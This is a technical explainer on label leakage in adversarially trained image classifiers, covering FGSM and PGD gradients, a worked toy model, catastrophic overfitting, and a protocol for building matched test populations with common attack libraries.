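# Detecting label leakage in adversarially trained classifiers

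## Adversarial training and what it means for a label to leak

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for each class. Small, deliberate changes to those numbers can make it misclassify the picture, even when a person can't see the difference. The altered pictures are called adversarial examples. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters some of the images at every training step to make the current model misclassify them, then trains the model to classify them correctly. After training, testers usually measure the model's robustness by altering the images in a separate test set and counting how many it still classifies correctly.

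The measure can fail through label leakage, which occurs when the construction of a perturbation puts information about the true label into the input and the model uses it. Many methods of altering an image need its correct class as an input, because they work by pushing the model away from that class. The alteration therefore depends on the correct class, and a model trained on enough such alterations can learn to infer the class from them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) described this effect as "label leaking" in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, after finding that a network classified attacked ImageNet photographs about ten percentage points more accurately than the originals.

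### The loss, its gradient and the budget

Training uses a loss, J(x, y), to measure how wrong the model is on an image x with respect to a label y. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to class y. If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01, it is about 4.6.

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels. Each entry of this input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), gives the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, can also compute this one, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and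 Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

The input gradient depends on the label. The blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* shows that, with cross-entropy, this gradient is a product of two factors. The first is the model's probabilities minus the label, which is written as a 1 for class y and a 0 for every other class. The second is how each class score responds to each pixel, which does not involve y. Suppose a model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. If the label is "cat", the first factor is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so a step along the gradient pushes against the cat score and in favour of the other two. If the label is "dog", the factor is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the step favours cat. The same model and photograph therefore produce a different perturbation for each label.

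An attacker with no limit could swap the cat for a photograph of a dog, which would prove nothing. The attack therefore has a budget, epsilon (ε in formulas), which is the largest change it may make to any pixel. Epsilon has to be read against the pixel scale, which differs between papers. Kurakin and colleagues always count from 0 to 255, where an epsilon of 8 allows a change of up to eight brightness levels in either direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses 0.3 for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and 8 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget is far larger, since 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale is about 76 levels out of 255.

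Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes do damage with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If the attack shifts each of n pixels by ε in the direction of its weight, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and an ε of 0.25 (on a 0-to-1 scale), that is 196 times the average weight. With more pixels, the score changes more, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

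### Single-step and multi-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which the same paper introduced, turns this argument into an attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so each pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss. Implementations then clip the result to the valid pixel range, as the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. FGSM is a single-step attack, meaning it computes one gradient and takes one step. It uses the label y once, to compute the loss. With an epsilon of 0.25 (0-to-1 scale), Goodfellow and colleagues got an undefended network to misclassify 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits.

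One long step works well if the loss keeps rising in a nearly straight line all the way to the edge of the budget. Where the loss curves, the step can overshoot the damaging region. A multi-step attack takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within epsilon of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one level per step on the 0-to-255 scale, with ten steps for an epsilon of 8 and twenty for an epsilon of 16. Mądry and colleagues train with a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that uses the same procedure but starts from a random point within epsilon of the original image. On CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 in training and twenty in their hardest test.

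A multi-step attack uses the true label y in the gradient at every step. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a defence for models that match images with text, defines its attack this way. Kurakin and colleagues found that label leakage vanished with multi-step attacks, even though these use the label many times rather than once. They suggested that this was probably because many small steps give a more varied and less predictable result. For a label to leak, then, the attack must use it and the model must be able to recognise what it did to the image.

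In both formulas, y can be any label. A true-label attack uses the image's correct label, a predicted-label attack uses the label the model predicts for the clean image, and a random-label attack uses a label chosen at random. The label used as y is the encoded label, whether or not it is correct. Another variant subtracts the gradient step, which moves the image towards a chosen class. Kurakin and colleagues used this variant with the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and preferred it to FGSM for their final experiments.

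### Training on attacked images

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mixture of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, computing the attack afresh as the model changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later gave the procedure a general form, as a search for the weights that minimise the worst loss any perturbation within the budget can cause:

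minimise over weights: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum of J(x + δ, y) over all permitted perturbations δ]

In this formulation, an attack approximates the inner maximum, with FGSM giving a rougher approximation than PGD. The quality of the approximation matters because the weights adapt to the perturbations the attack actually produces, which may be a small and unrepresentative subset of those permitted.

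The loop that Kurakin and colleagues built for ImageNet runs as follows.

1. Read a batch of 32 training images with their labels.
2. Attack 16 of them, using the network in its current state.
3. Put the attacked versions in place of the 16 originals, each with its true label as the answer to learn, and leave the other 16 images clean.
4. Take one training step on the mixed batch, then start again with the next.

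The attacked images count for less than the clean ones in the loss:

loss = (sum of the 16 clean losses + 0.3 × sum of the 16 attacked losses) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

The attacked images make up half the batch but carry about 23% of the weight in the loss. Kurakin and colleagues chose 16 attacked images per batch by experiment. Attacking more than half the batch did not significantly improve accuracy on attacked images, and it lowered accuracy on clean ones by up to one further percentage point. They also drew a new epsilon for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and more often small than large, because networks trained at a single epsilon became robust only to that epsilon.

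When the attack in this loop is FGSM, training uses the true label twice, first to compute the perturbation in step 2 and then as the target output in step 3. Because training favors anything in the input that helps lower the loss, the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation instead of the picture. The developer is entitled to use the labels in the training data this way, but a problem arises when the network is tested.

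Developers still use single-step adversarial training, partly because it takes little compute. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes single-step training as potentially both efficient and robust, but also studies its tendency to leave a model defenceless against multi-step attacks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a text detector trained with a single FGSM step, from a random start, on the numerical representation of each malicious example. The step follows the gradient of the loss for the label "malicious", and the example keeps that label. If benign examples never receive such a step, any recognisable trace of it would mark an input as malicious. This is a reason to test whether the detector exploits the trace, though not evidence that it does.

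### When a label has leaked

Kurakin and colleagues define label leakage for individual images. An image's label has leaked if and only if the model correctly classifies the attacked image when the attack used the true label, but misclassifies a corresponding attacked image when the attack did not use it.

Suppose we attack one photograph of a cat twice within the same budget, once using the true label, "cat", and once using a label chosen without using the true one. The model may classify both versions correctly, or neither. If it misclassifies only the version built with the true label, that label made the attack stronger, as it should. Label leakage is the remaining case, in which the model correctly classifies only the version built with the true label.

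The leak count is the number of such images in a test set. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier of 2014 and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, at an epsilon of 0.3 (on a 0-to-1 scale). Nobody had noticed the leak because the overall accuracy figures looked normal, with the classifier still making more errors on attacked digits than on clean ones at that epsilon.

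The word "corresponding" in the definition does not specify which label replaces the true one. Different replacements will give different leak counts, so a report should name the comparison attack alongside any count. A single image that meets the criterion is also weak evidence of leakage, because two different perturbations can put an image on opposite sides of a decision boundary by chance.

Other authors use the phrase for the symptom. The blog post quoted above defines label leaking as a lower error on attacked images than on clean ones. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports "label leaking" in that sense even when the attack had no access to true labels, and treats it as a natural result of adversarial training. Malik and colleagues count an image as leaked if the model misclassifies the clean version but classifies it correctly after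 a true-label attack followed by their type of correction. Their model is frozen and has had no adversarial training. These phenomena may well be related, but they are not interchangeable, and high accuracy on attacked images is a symptom that could have more than one cause.

Label leakage matters because the model is supposed to infer the label from the picture. The tester knows the true label, and an attack that uses it can reveal it to the model through the altered picture, so the score overstates the model's robustness. The attacker's knowledge of the label is not itself the problem, since real attackers often have it too. Someone who alters a photograph of their own cat knows that it shows a cat. But a real attacker who sees that a method helps the model will switch to another. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large epsilon did poorly on clean images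 and had no robustness against PGD. They also call this label leaking, but explain it as overfitting to a very restricted set of attacked images, which could happen without the network reading any label. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that the robustness was false than that leaked labels were the cause.

In clinical machine learning, "label leakage" means that a dataset's features already contain the answer. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes hospital models that predict the outcome of an admission from diagnostic codes that staff finalise only after discharge. In split learning, two organisations train one model without pooling their data. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for the exposure of one party's private labels through the gradients it sends to the other.

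A tester who suspects a leak from adversarial training first prepares a set of clean images and attacked versions of the same images, using attacks that differ only in the label they encode. The tester compares accuracy on the clean and attacked images, then replaces the true label in the attack with a predicted or random one to see whether the model's advantage on attacked images disappears. The predicted label equals the true label on every image that the model classifies correctly when clean, so any systematic difference between the true-label and predicted-label attacks must come from the initially misclassified images, which the tester tracks separately. Before blaming the label, the tester must rule out other faults that produce similar results, such as catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy suddenly collapses under multi-step attacks but stays high under the single-step attack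 used in training. If the label is still the best explanation, the developer retrains the model with an attack that does not use it, and the tester repeats the comparisons on the new model.

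## How a perturbation comes to carry the label

For a gradient attack, the derivative of the loss shows exactly where the label enters the image. The evidence on whether a network can then use the label is much less settled.

### The label's term in the gradient

A classifier first computes a score zₖ for each class k, then turns the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss for a label y is −log p_y, which works out as

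J(x, y) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y

Differentiating the first term with respect to the pixels gives Σₖ exp(zₖ)∇zₖ divided by Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the average of the score gradients, weighted by the probabilities. The whole input gradient is therefore

∇ₓJ(x, y) = Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ − ∇z_y

The sum runs over all the classes and comes out the same whatever label the attacker uses. Only the last term depends on y.

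With two classes, A and B, the gradient for label A is p_B(∇z_B − ∇z_A), and the gradient for label B is p_A(∇z_A − ∇z_B). These point in exactly opposite directions. FGSM keeps only the signs, so the two possible perturbations of an image are the same pattern with every plus and minus swapped. The perturbation carries the label even when the network is confident, because a small p_B, such as 0.0001, shrinks the gradient for label A but doesn't change its signs.

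With more classes, the patterns are no longer exact opposites, but those within a class still have something in common. The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so each class's score is a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers, with separate weights for each class. He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that the label acts through these weights. Every true-label attack on a cat pushes against the same "cat" weights, although the way those weights translate into pixel changes differs from image to image. A network might learn to recognise this shared component, but it receives only the sum of picture and perturbation, so it has to tell the two apart.

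### What an attack without the label cannot add

Suppose an attack computes the attacked image as x′ = g(x, u), where u is random noise, independent of the image and its label. The function g can be any function, including one that uses the network's weights, gradients and predictions. The weights depend on the training labels, but they are fixed before testing, so they add no information about a particular test image's label beyond what is in the image. Predicted-label attacks, random-label attacks and steps towards the class that the network finds least likely all have this form.

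An attack that computes the attacked image x′ = g(x, u) from only the clean image x and random noise u can't raise the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve. Given any classifier h for attacked images, someone with only the clean image can draw the noise, compute g(x, u) and apply h to the result. This procedure classifies clean images, and on average it is right exactly as often as h is on attacked ones, so h can't beat the best classifier of clean images. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, I(y; x′) ≤ I(y; x), where y is the true label and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The argument fails if g also takes the true label, because someone with only the clean image couldn't compute g.

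The bound applies to the best possible classifier, but the one a tester measures may be much worse. A two-class model that gets 40% of clean images right will score 60% on attacked images if a predicted-label attack flips every answer. No label has leaked, since reversing the model's answers on the clean images would also give 60%. Accuracy can therefore rise under a label-free attack, and when it does, the model was making poor use of the information in the clean image.

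### A toy model that leaks

The following classifier is an invented illustration, small enough to work through by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, and there are two inputs. The first, c, stands for the content of the picture. It is also +1 or −1, and it matches the label in 80% of cases. The second, t, stands for a faint pattern that is absent from clean images, so t = 0 there. The score is

f = c + 6(t − 4t³)

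and the model answers +1 if f is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f)), which is cross-entropy for two classes. The attack can't touch c and may move t by at most 1 in either direction.

The attack is meant to raise the loss for the encoded label ℓ by moving t so that f shifts away from ℓ. The slope of f with respect to t is 6(1 − 12t²), which is 6 at t = 0. That slope implies that a positive t raises the score and a negative t lowers it, so a single-step attack sets t = −ℓ. But the cubic term outweighs the linear term at that distance. At t = 1, the value of 6(t − 4t³) is −18, whereas extrapolating from the slope at zero gives +6. At t = −ℓ the value is +18ℓ, so the score is c + 18ℓ. The content c is too small to change the prediction, so the model always answers ℓ.

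| Attack | Final value of t | Score f | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0 | c | 80% |
| Single-step, true label | −y | c + 18y | 100% |
| Single-step, predicted label | −c | 19c | 80% |
| Single-step, random label | −ℓ | c + 18ℓ | 50% |
| Multi-step, true label, steps of 0.05 | −0.25y or −0.30y | about c − 1.13y or c − 1.15y | 0% |

On clean inputs, the model can use only c, which is right 80% of the time. The true-label attack encodes the true label in t, and the model then classifies every input correctly, including the 20% for which c is misleading.

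Under the predicted-label attack, the encoded label t is the model's clean prediction, c. The model repeats that prediction, so the attack neither corrects nor introduces errors. This agrees with the information argument, because t is a copy of c and adds no information beyond it. Under the random-label attack, the model still predicts the encoded label every time, but that label matches the true one only half the time, so accuracy is at chance.

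The multi-step attack starts in the same direction but recomputes the slope after every step of 0.05. The slope changes sign where t² = 1/12, about 0.29 from zero, so the attack moves t to −0.30y, steps back to −0.25y, and keeps alternating between the two. At both points the pattern shifts the score by more than 1.1 against the true label. Since c can contribute only 1 in the label's favour, the classifier gets every example wrong, starting from the fourth step. These damaging values of t are within the budget, but the single-step attack misses them because its one step goes past them.

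Training on single-step attacks would favour this model over one that ignores t. Its loss on inputs attacked with the true label is almost zero, whereas a model that ignores t can't have an average loss below about 0.50, because c is wrong in a fifth of cases. The formula was chosen to make the model leak, so this example doesn't show that real networks learn such a function.

In any network, as in the toy model, FGSM with the true label changes the loss to first order by epsilon times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which can't be negative. If the loss still ends up lower, it must have curved downwards somewhere along the step. Cross-entropy can't curve downwards when the scores are linear in the pixels, so FGSM never lowers the true label's loss in a purely linear classifier.

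Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found strong curvature of this kind in networks after single-step adversarial training. They argue that such training has two very different ideal solutions. In one, no permitted perturbation does much damage. In the other, the loss curves so sharply near each image that following a single gradient produces only weak perturbations. A single-step attack reached 19% of the loss found by a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3 network, and 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average size of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the single-step attack weakened because the gradients pointed in the wrong direction, not because they had vanished.

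The attack used to train that network stepped towards the least likely class and never used the true label. So a network can learn to weaken a single-step attack without any label leaking. In the toy model, the reversed slope both spoils the attack and reveals the label, but Tramèr and colleagues showed only that the attack got worse.

### When a network can use the label

An attacked image can carry its label without helping the network classify it. In a comparison by Kurakin and colleagues after 90,000 training steps, a network with no adversarial training classified 76.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly, but only 37.9% after FGSM with an epsilon of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale). A network trained on FGSM images classified 74.9% of clean images correctly and 85.3% after the same attack. The attack encoded the true label in the images in both cases, but only the second network's training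 had rewarded using it to classify them.

The size of the perturbation also matters. The FGSM-trained network scored 79.3% at an epsilon of 2, 82.8% at 4 and 85.3% at 8, then slipped to 83.2% at 16. He and colleagues suggest that a larger epsilon embeds a stronger signal. When they trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images from CIFAR-10, catastrophic overfitting set in at epoch 23 with an epsilon of 8/255 (0-to-1 scale) but at epoch 10 with 16/255. For each of two network designs, they also attacked a single test image with each of the ten class labels in turn, gradually lengthening the step. A short step lowered the probability of the encoded class, as an attack should. Close to the full budget, that probability rose instead, for wrong labels as well as the right one. The same reversal occurred in the toy model, but two plotted images are too few to show how common it is.

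Single-step attacks can leak the label, but multi-step attacks generally don't. Kurakin and colleagues saw weaker leakage with other single-step methods that use the true label. They explain its absence under multi-step attacks by saying that many steps give a more varied and less predictable result, but this is a conjecture, and they report no measurements of either property.

The toy model suggests another possible reason. After the multi-step attack, t is either −0.25y or −0.30y, so its sign reveals the label as reliably as after a single step. A second classifier with access to t could score 100%. The toy model fails because the attack followed that model's slope and stopped where it did the most damage. On this view, the label may be easy to find in a multi-step perturbation, but the attack keeps searching for inputs that the attacked network misclassifies. The two explanations are compatible,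 but Kurakin and colleagues' work provides no direct experimental support for either.

If the second explanation is right, step size should matter as much as the number of steps. In the toy model, a multi-step attack with steps of 0.6 alternates between t = 0 and t = −0.6y, and accuracy never drops below 80%. He et al. found something similar in training, where extra steps did not prevent catastrophic overfitting when epsilon was 16/255 and the steps were 12/255 or larger. Malik et al. found that multi-step attacks can also leak the label to defences that correct the features of a frozen image-text model.

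Leakage of the kind that Kurakin and colleagues described therefore depends on four conditions. The attack must use the true label, and it must leave a pattern regular enough to recognise, which one large step tends to do. The perturbation must be big enough for the pattern to show up against the image. Finally, the network must have trained on such images with the true label as the target. Only the first condition follows from the mathematics. The others come from experiments on a few networks, and it is uncertain how strictly each one holds.

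### Catastrophic overfitting as a learned trigger

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares catastrophic overfitting with two kinds of deliberate tampering with training data. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern, called a trigger, in some of the training images so that the trained model assigns any image with the trigger to a chosen class. Unlearnable data are images whose owner has added small perturbations to stop others from training on them. The labels stay correct, but a model trained on the data learns the perturbations and does badly on clean images.

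Zhao and colleagues argue that in all three cases the model relies too heavily on a trigger, which it processes along a separate internal pathway. In catastrophic overfitting, the attack generates the trigger from the label and the current network, without anyone planting it, and training then strengthens the network's response to it. They describe the result as a weak-trigger version of unlearnable data. If they are right, catastrophic overfitting is closely related to label leakage and may result from leakage dominating a network's response to attacked images.

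A classifier trained with FGSM can behave like a backdoored one. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM from a random start, with an epsilon of 16/255 (0-to-1 scale). By the end, the model classified 80.8% of clean images and 76.6% of FGSM images correctly, but 0% after ten steps of PGD. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 39.4%, 47.4% and 0%, so the model was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. A backdoored model likewise does well on images with the trigger and has no defence against other attacks, but these similar results don't establish that the two behaviours have the same cause.

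To look for a separate pathway, Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between the perturbations of different classes. The classes were clearly distinct in a model that was still stable at epoch 5, but overlapped completely in the collapsed model at epoch 20, with a reported distance of zero. They infer that a new pathway, which does not depend on the class, had come to dominate the gradient. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account, in which the perturbations must reveal the class. They answer that the class-specific trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation. A distance of exactly zero would leave no such part in the perturbation taken by itself, although the label could still show in how the perturbation relates to the picture.

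He et al. have more direct evidence that parts of a network specialise. They removed a single first-layer channel, the one whose output varied most, from a collapsed ResNet-18. Accuracy on FGSM images fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on clean images changed by only 0.4 percentage points. Doing the same to a network that had not collapsed lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. The separation was less clean in a wider network with only 16 channels in that layer, where removing one lowered accuracy by 92.4 points on FGSM images and 10.4 on clean ones.

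In their central experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested for a trigger that all images of a class share. During training they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a penalty that pushed new perturbations away from their class average. If the network depends on a pattern common to the class, suppressing that pattern should prevent the collapse. It did in all eight combinations of two networks, two datasets and two training methods. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, final accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 0% to 34.0% for FGSM with a random start, and from 11.4% to 37.3% for a variant that starts from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs. The variant needed a penalty a hundred times as strong, and its clean accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 59.7%.

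This shows that the penalty prevents the collapse in these settings. Zhao and colleagues say it also confirms that class-specific triggers exist, but the penalty might work simply by making the perturbations more varied, since other constraints on training also prevent the collapse, including some that make no reference to classes. A control with the class averages shuffled between classes would help separate these explanations. A more direct test would be to extract the trigger for one class, add it to images of another, and check whether the network assigns them to the trigger's class. Zhao and colleagues leave extracting triggers to future work, along with the question of whether an extracted trigger could be used to cause the collapse deliberately.

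Other work gives that prediction some support. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that, after the collapse, label information from certain images can transfer to others and make the network much more likely to assign them the intended label. He et al. also found that collapsed networks often follow a wrong encoded label. Both results fit the idea of a learned trigger better than the similarity in scores does, although transfer from certain images is weaker evidence than a universal trigger for each class would be.

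Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy for catastrophic overfitting on unlearnable data. The remedy penalizes unusually large deviations in the network's weights. When the data carried class-wide perturbations of 4/255, ordinary training gave 17.5% accuracy on clean images, and adding the penalty raised it to 86.7%. At 6/255 the penalty raised accuracy from 10.1% to 86.5%. At 8/255 it raised accuracy only from 9.9% to 46.6%, while adversarial training still reached 86.3%. They argue that a stronger perturbation lets the network link it to the label without any abnormal weights, and they take the pattern as further support for calling catastrophic overfitting the weak-trigger case. That is plausible, but the penalty could help with both problems even if their causes differ.

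Zhao and colleagues also compared FGSM training with PGD training to explain why only the single-step method collapses. Within a class, FGSM perturbations were less alike than PGD perturbations, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform. This is a problem for the simplest reading of Kurakin and colleagues' conjecture, because if diversity prevented leakage, one would expect FGSM perturbations to be more alike. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless conclude that FGSM's restricted directions cause the collapse, which their similarity measurements don't show. The conjecture may still hold in a subtler form, since perturbations can differ from one another and still be predictable to the network that generated them.

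Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, explains the collapse without a trigger. Pan saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255. Over one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. In Pan's account, the weights drift because the training loss barely constrains them. The training attack eventually has no effect, so the network is in practice training on clean images.

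If an attack has no effect, accuracy should be about the same on attacked and clean images. Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, 76.6% on attacked images and 80.8% on clean ones, is roughly what Pan's account predicts. But the network in which He and colleagues removed a channel scored 99.3% on FGSM images and 75.9% on clean ones, a 23-point gain that an attack with no effect could not produce. The training conditions also differed, because He and colleagues started the attack from the unaltered image and switched off weight decay, a standard restraint on the size of the weights, to make the collapse occur reliably. Catastrophic overfitting may take more than one form, and perhaps only some collapsed networks use the label information in the perturbation.

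## Building matched test populations

A tester has to measure whether a particular network uses label information in a perturbation. The tester makes several copies of one held-out test set, called populations, alters each one differently, and compares the model's answers. Every image appears in every population, so easy and hard images are equally common in all of them, and a difference in accuracy must come from the perturbation.

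The test images should not have been used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Kurakin and colleagues used the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, which doesn't overlap with the training set.

### The seven populations

In the table, x is the clean image, y its true label and ε the budget. Results are clipped to the valid pixel range.

| Population | Each image becomes |
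|---|---|
| Clean | x |
| True-label attack | x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)) |
| Predicted-label attack | x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, p)), where p is the model's answer on x |
| Random-label attack | x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, r)), where r is a random wrong class |
| Least-likely-class attack | x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, m)), where m is the class with the lowest probability on x |
| Random noise | x + ε · s, where s is +1 or −1 at random for each pixel |
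| Multi-step attack | the result of many small steps within ε, using y |

The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the weights, put the model in evaluation mode and give every image a permanent number.
2. Classify the clean images, and save p and m for each.
3. Draw r for each image and save it.
4. Compute every attack from the clean image, with the same epsilon and the same clipping.
5. Classify all seven populations and save each answer under the image's number.

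The tester keeps every image, including those on which an attack fails. When Kurakin and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between networks, they kept only the images that the first network classified correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked. That filter suits a study of transfer, but here it would discard the images that the network misclassifies when clean, which are the only ones that can raise accuracy under attack above accuracy on clean images.

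The initially correct images also serve as a check, because their true-label and predicted-label versions should match pixel for pixel. If they differ, something other than the label has changed between the two runs.

The random-label attack needs to draw r only from the incorrect classes. Drawing from all the classes would pick the true one for about 10% of images with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand. A code listing on GitHub has this error because it adds a random offset between 0 and 999 to the true label, and an offset of 0 leaves the label unchanged. Starting the range at 1 fixes it.

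But excluding the true class requires knowing it, so the attack is no longer strictly label-free. A model that could decode r perfectly could rule out one class. With ten classes, this hardly matters, because it raises the accuracy of a blind guess only from 10% to 11%. With two classes, only the true class would remain, so a tester should draw from both classes and analyse the images with right and wrong encoded labels separately.

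A step away from a wrong class tends to favour the right one, as the "dog" label did for the cat photograph earlier. An ordinary model may therefore do better under the random-label attack than on clean images, even if it hasn't learned to read labels from the perturbations. For this population, the tester should count how often the model predicts the random label r as well as how often it is right. Kurakin and colleagues' random-class method steps towards the random class, which makes it a real attack on an ordinary model but a poorer match for the true-label attack.

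The noise has to match the attack in size. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full epsilon, and so does randomly adding or subtracting epsilon at each pixel. Kurakin and colleagues also tried noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half epsilon, truncated at ±epsilon. That noise moves a pixel by only a little over a third of epsilon on average.

| Pair | What the comparison isolates |
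|---|---|
| Clean and random noise | The effect of the size of the change, without a direction |
| Random noise and predicted-label attack | The effect of following the model's gradient |
| Clean and true-label attack | The whole effect of the attack, damage and leaked label together |
| True-label and predicted-label attack | The effect of the true label on initially misclassified images |
| True-label and random-label attack | The effect of encoding a right or a wrong label |
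| True-label and least-likely-class attack | Whether accuracy survives without the true label, though the direction of the step changes too |
| True-label single-step and multi-step attack | The effect of recomputing the gradient along the way |

### Which label the library uses

Most testers run attacks from a software library, and the libraries differ in how they handle a missing label. If the caller supplies none, FGSM in the *attacks module* of an older CleverHans version uses the model's predictions, to avoid label leaking according to the documentation. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox does the same, as does AdverTorch for untargeted attacks. Torchattacks requires the caller to pass labels, and passing the dataset's own labels produces a true-label attack. Foolbox attacks also use a label that the caller supplies. TensorFlow's Neural Structured Learning package uses the true label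 by default.

Two testers can therefore run different attacks on the same model and both report "accuracy under FGSM". A tester who relies on the default in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox could miss a leak that a tester using Torchattacks would find. Passing the label explicitly every time is safer, even when it is the predicted label.

The step can also go in the wrong direction. Torchattacks' random and least-likely target modes move the image towards the target class. The least-likely mode suits the population in the table. For the random-label attack, the tester should keep the default mode and pass r in place of the true label.

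### Epsilon, clipping and random starts

The default epsilon for FGSM is 0.3 in both CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, almost ten times the 8/255 that Torchattacks uses for images on a 0-to-1 scale. Some code, including the GitHub listing, uses a scale from −1 to 1, where an epsilon of 8/255 allows a change of only four brightness levels out of 255. If the model rescales its inputs, the tester should apply epsilon before the rescaling.

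Epsilon may vary between images. In an older version of Foolbox, FGSM increases the step size until the model misclassifies the image. This is useful for finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but the resulting population mixes many epsilon values, and hard-to-fool images get the largest perturbations.

Clipping has to match as well. CleverHans doesn't clip FGSM images unless the caller sets limits, whereas Torchattacks always clips them to between 0 and 1. An unclipped attack can push a white pixel above 1, a value that never occurs in a clean image. Clipping prevents this but also shrinks some changes, so a pixel at 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, whatever the budget. Clipping may shrink attacks and noise by different amounts, so the tester should measure the average change after clipping in each population. Saving attacked images as JPEG files alters them again, so it is better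 to keep the exact pixel values.

Library defaults are rarely suitable for the noise population. Torchattacks adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 25 brightness levels) and doesn't cap it at epsilon. Foolbox can fix the largest change at epsilon, but it draws the noise uniformly, so the average change is only about half of epsilon. Its repeated-noise attacks take 100 draws per image by default, so they are a weak search for a misclassification and shouldn't replace a single random draw.

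Random starts add differences unrelated to the label. PGD begins from a random point by default in Torchattacks and Foolbox, while FGSM in Foolbox begins from the clean image. If the tester runs a random-start attack once with y and once with p, the two versions of an image the classifier initially gets right will differ even though y and p are the same. The tester can restore the match by saving one starting point per image and using it for every label. Some GPU calculations also vary slightly between runs, which can flip the sign of a gradient entry close to zero. The Torchattacks instructions give a setting that makes them repeatable.

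The multi-step attack also needs a stated step size and number of steps. Torchattacks uses ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, while Foolbox uses 40 steps, each one-thirtieth of epsilon. Torchattacks also offers TPGD, a multi-step attack that uses no labels. A tester can add it to check whether a result depends on giving the multi-step attack the true label.

### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract an average from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation. During training, these layers compute both figures from the current batch. In evaluation mode, they use fixed figures accumulated during training.

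If the tester leaves the model in training mode, its output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. This matters because test batches are usually all clean or all attacked. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 across a clean batch and 2 across an attacked one. In the attacked batch, the batch normalization layer divides the feature's value in every image by 2 instead of 1, and later layers can respond to the difference. The whole batch then carries a sign of the attack that no single image would carry. Sorting the images by class makes this worse, because the batch statistics can then also reflect the class.

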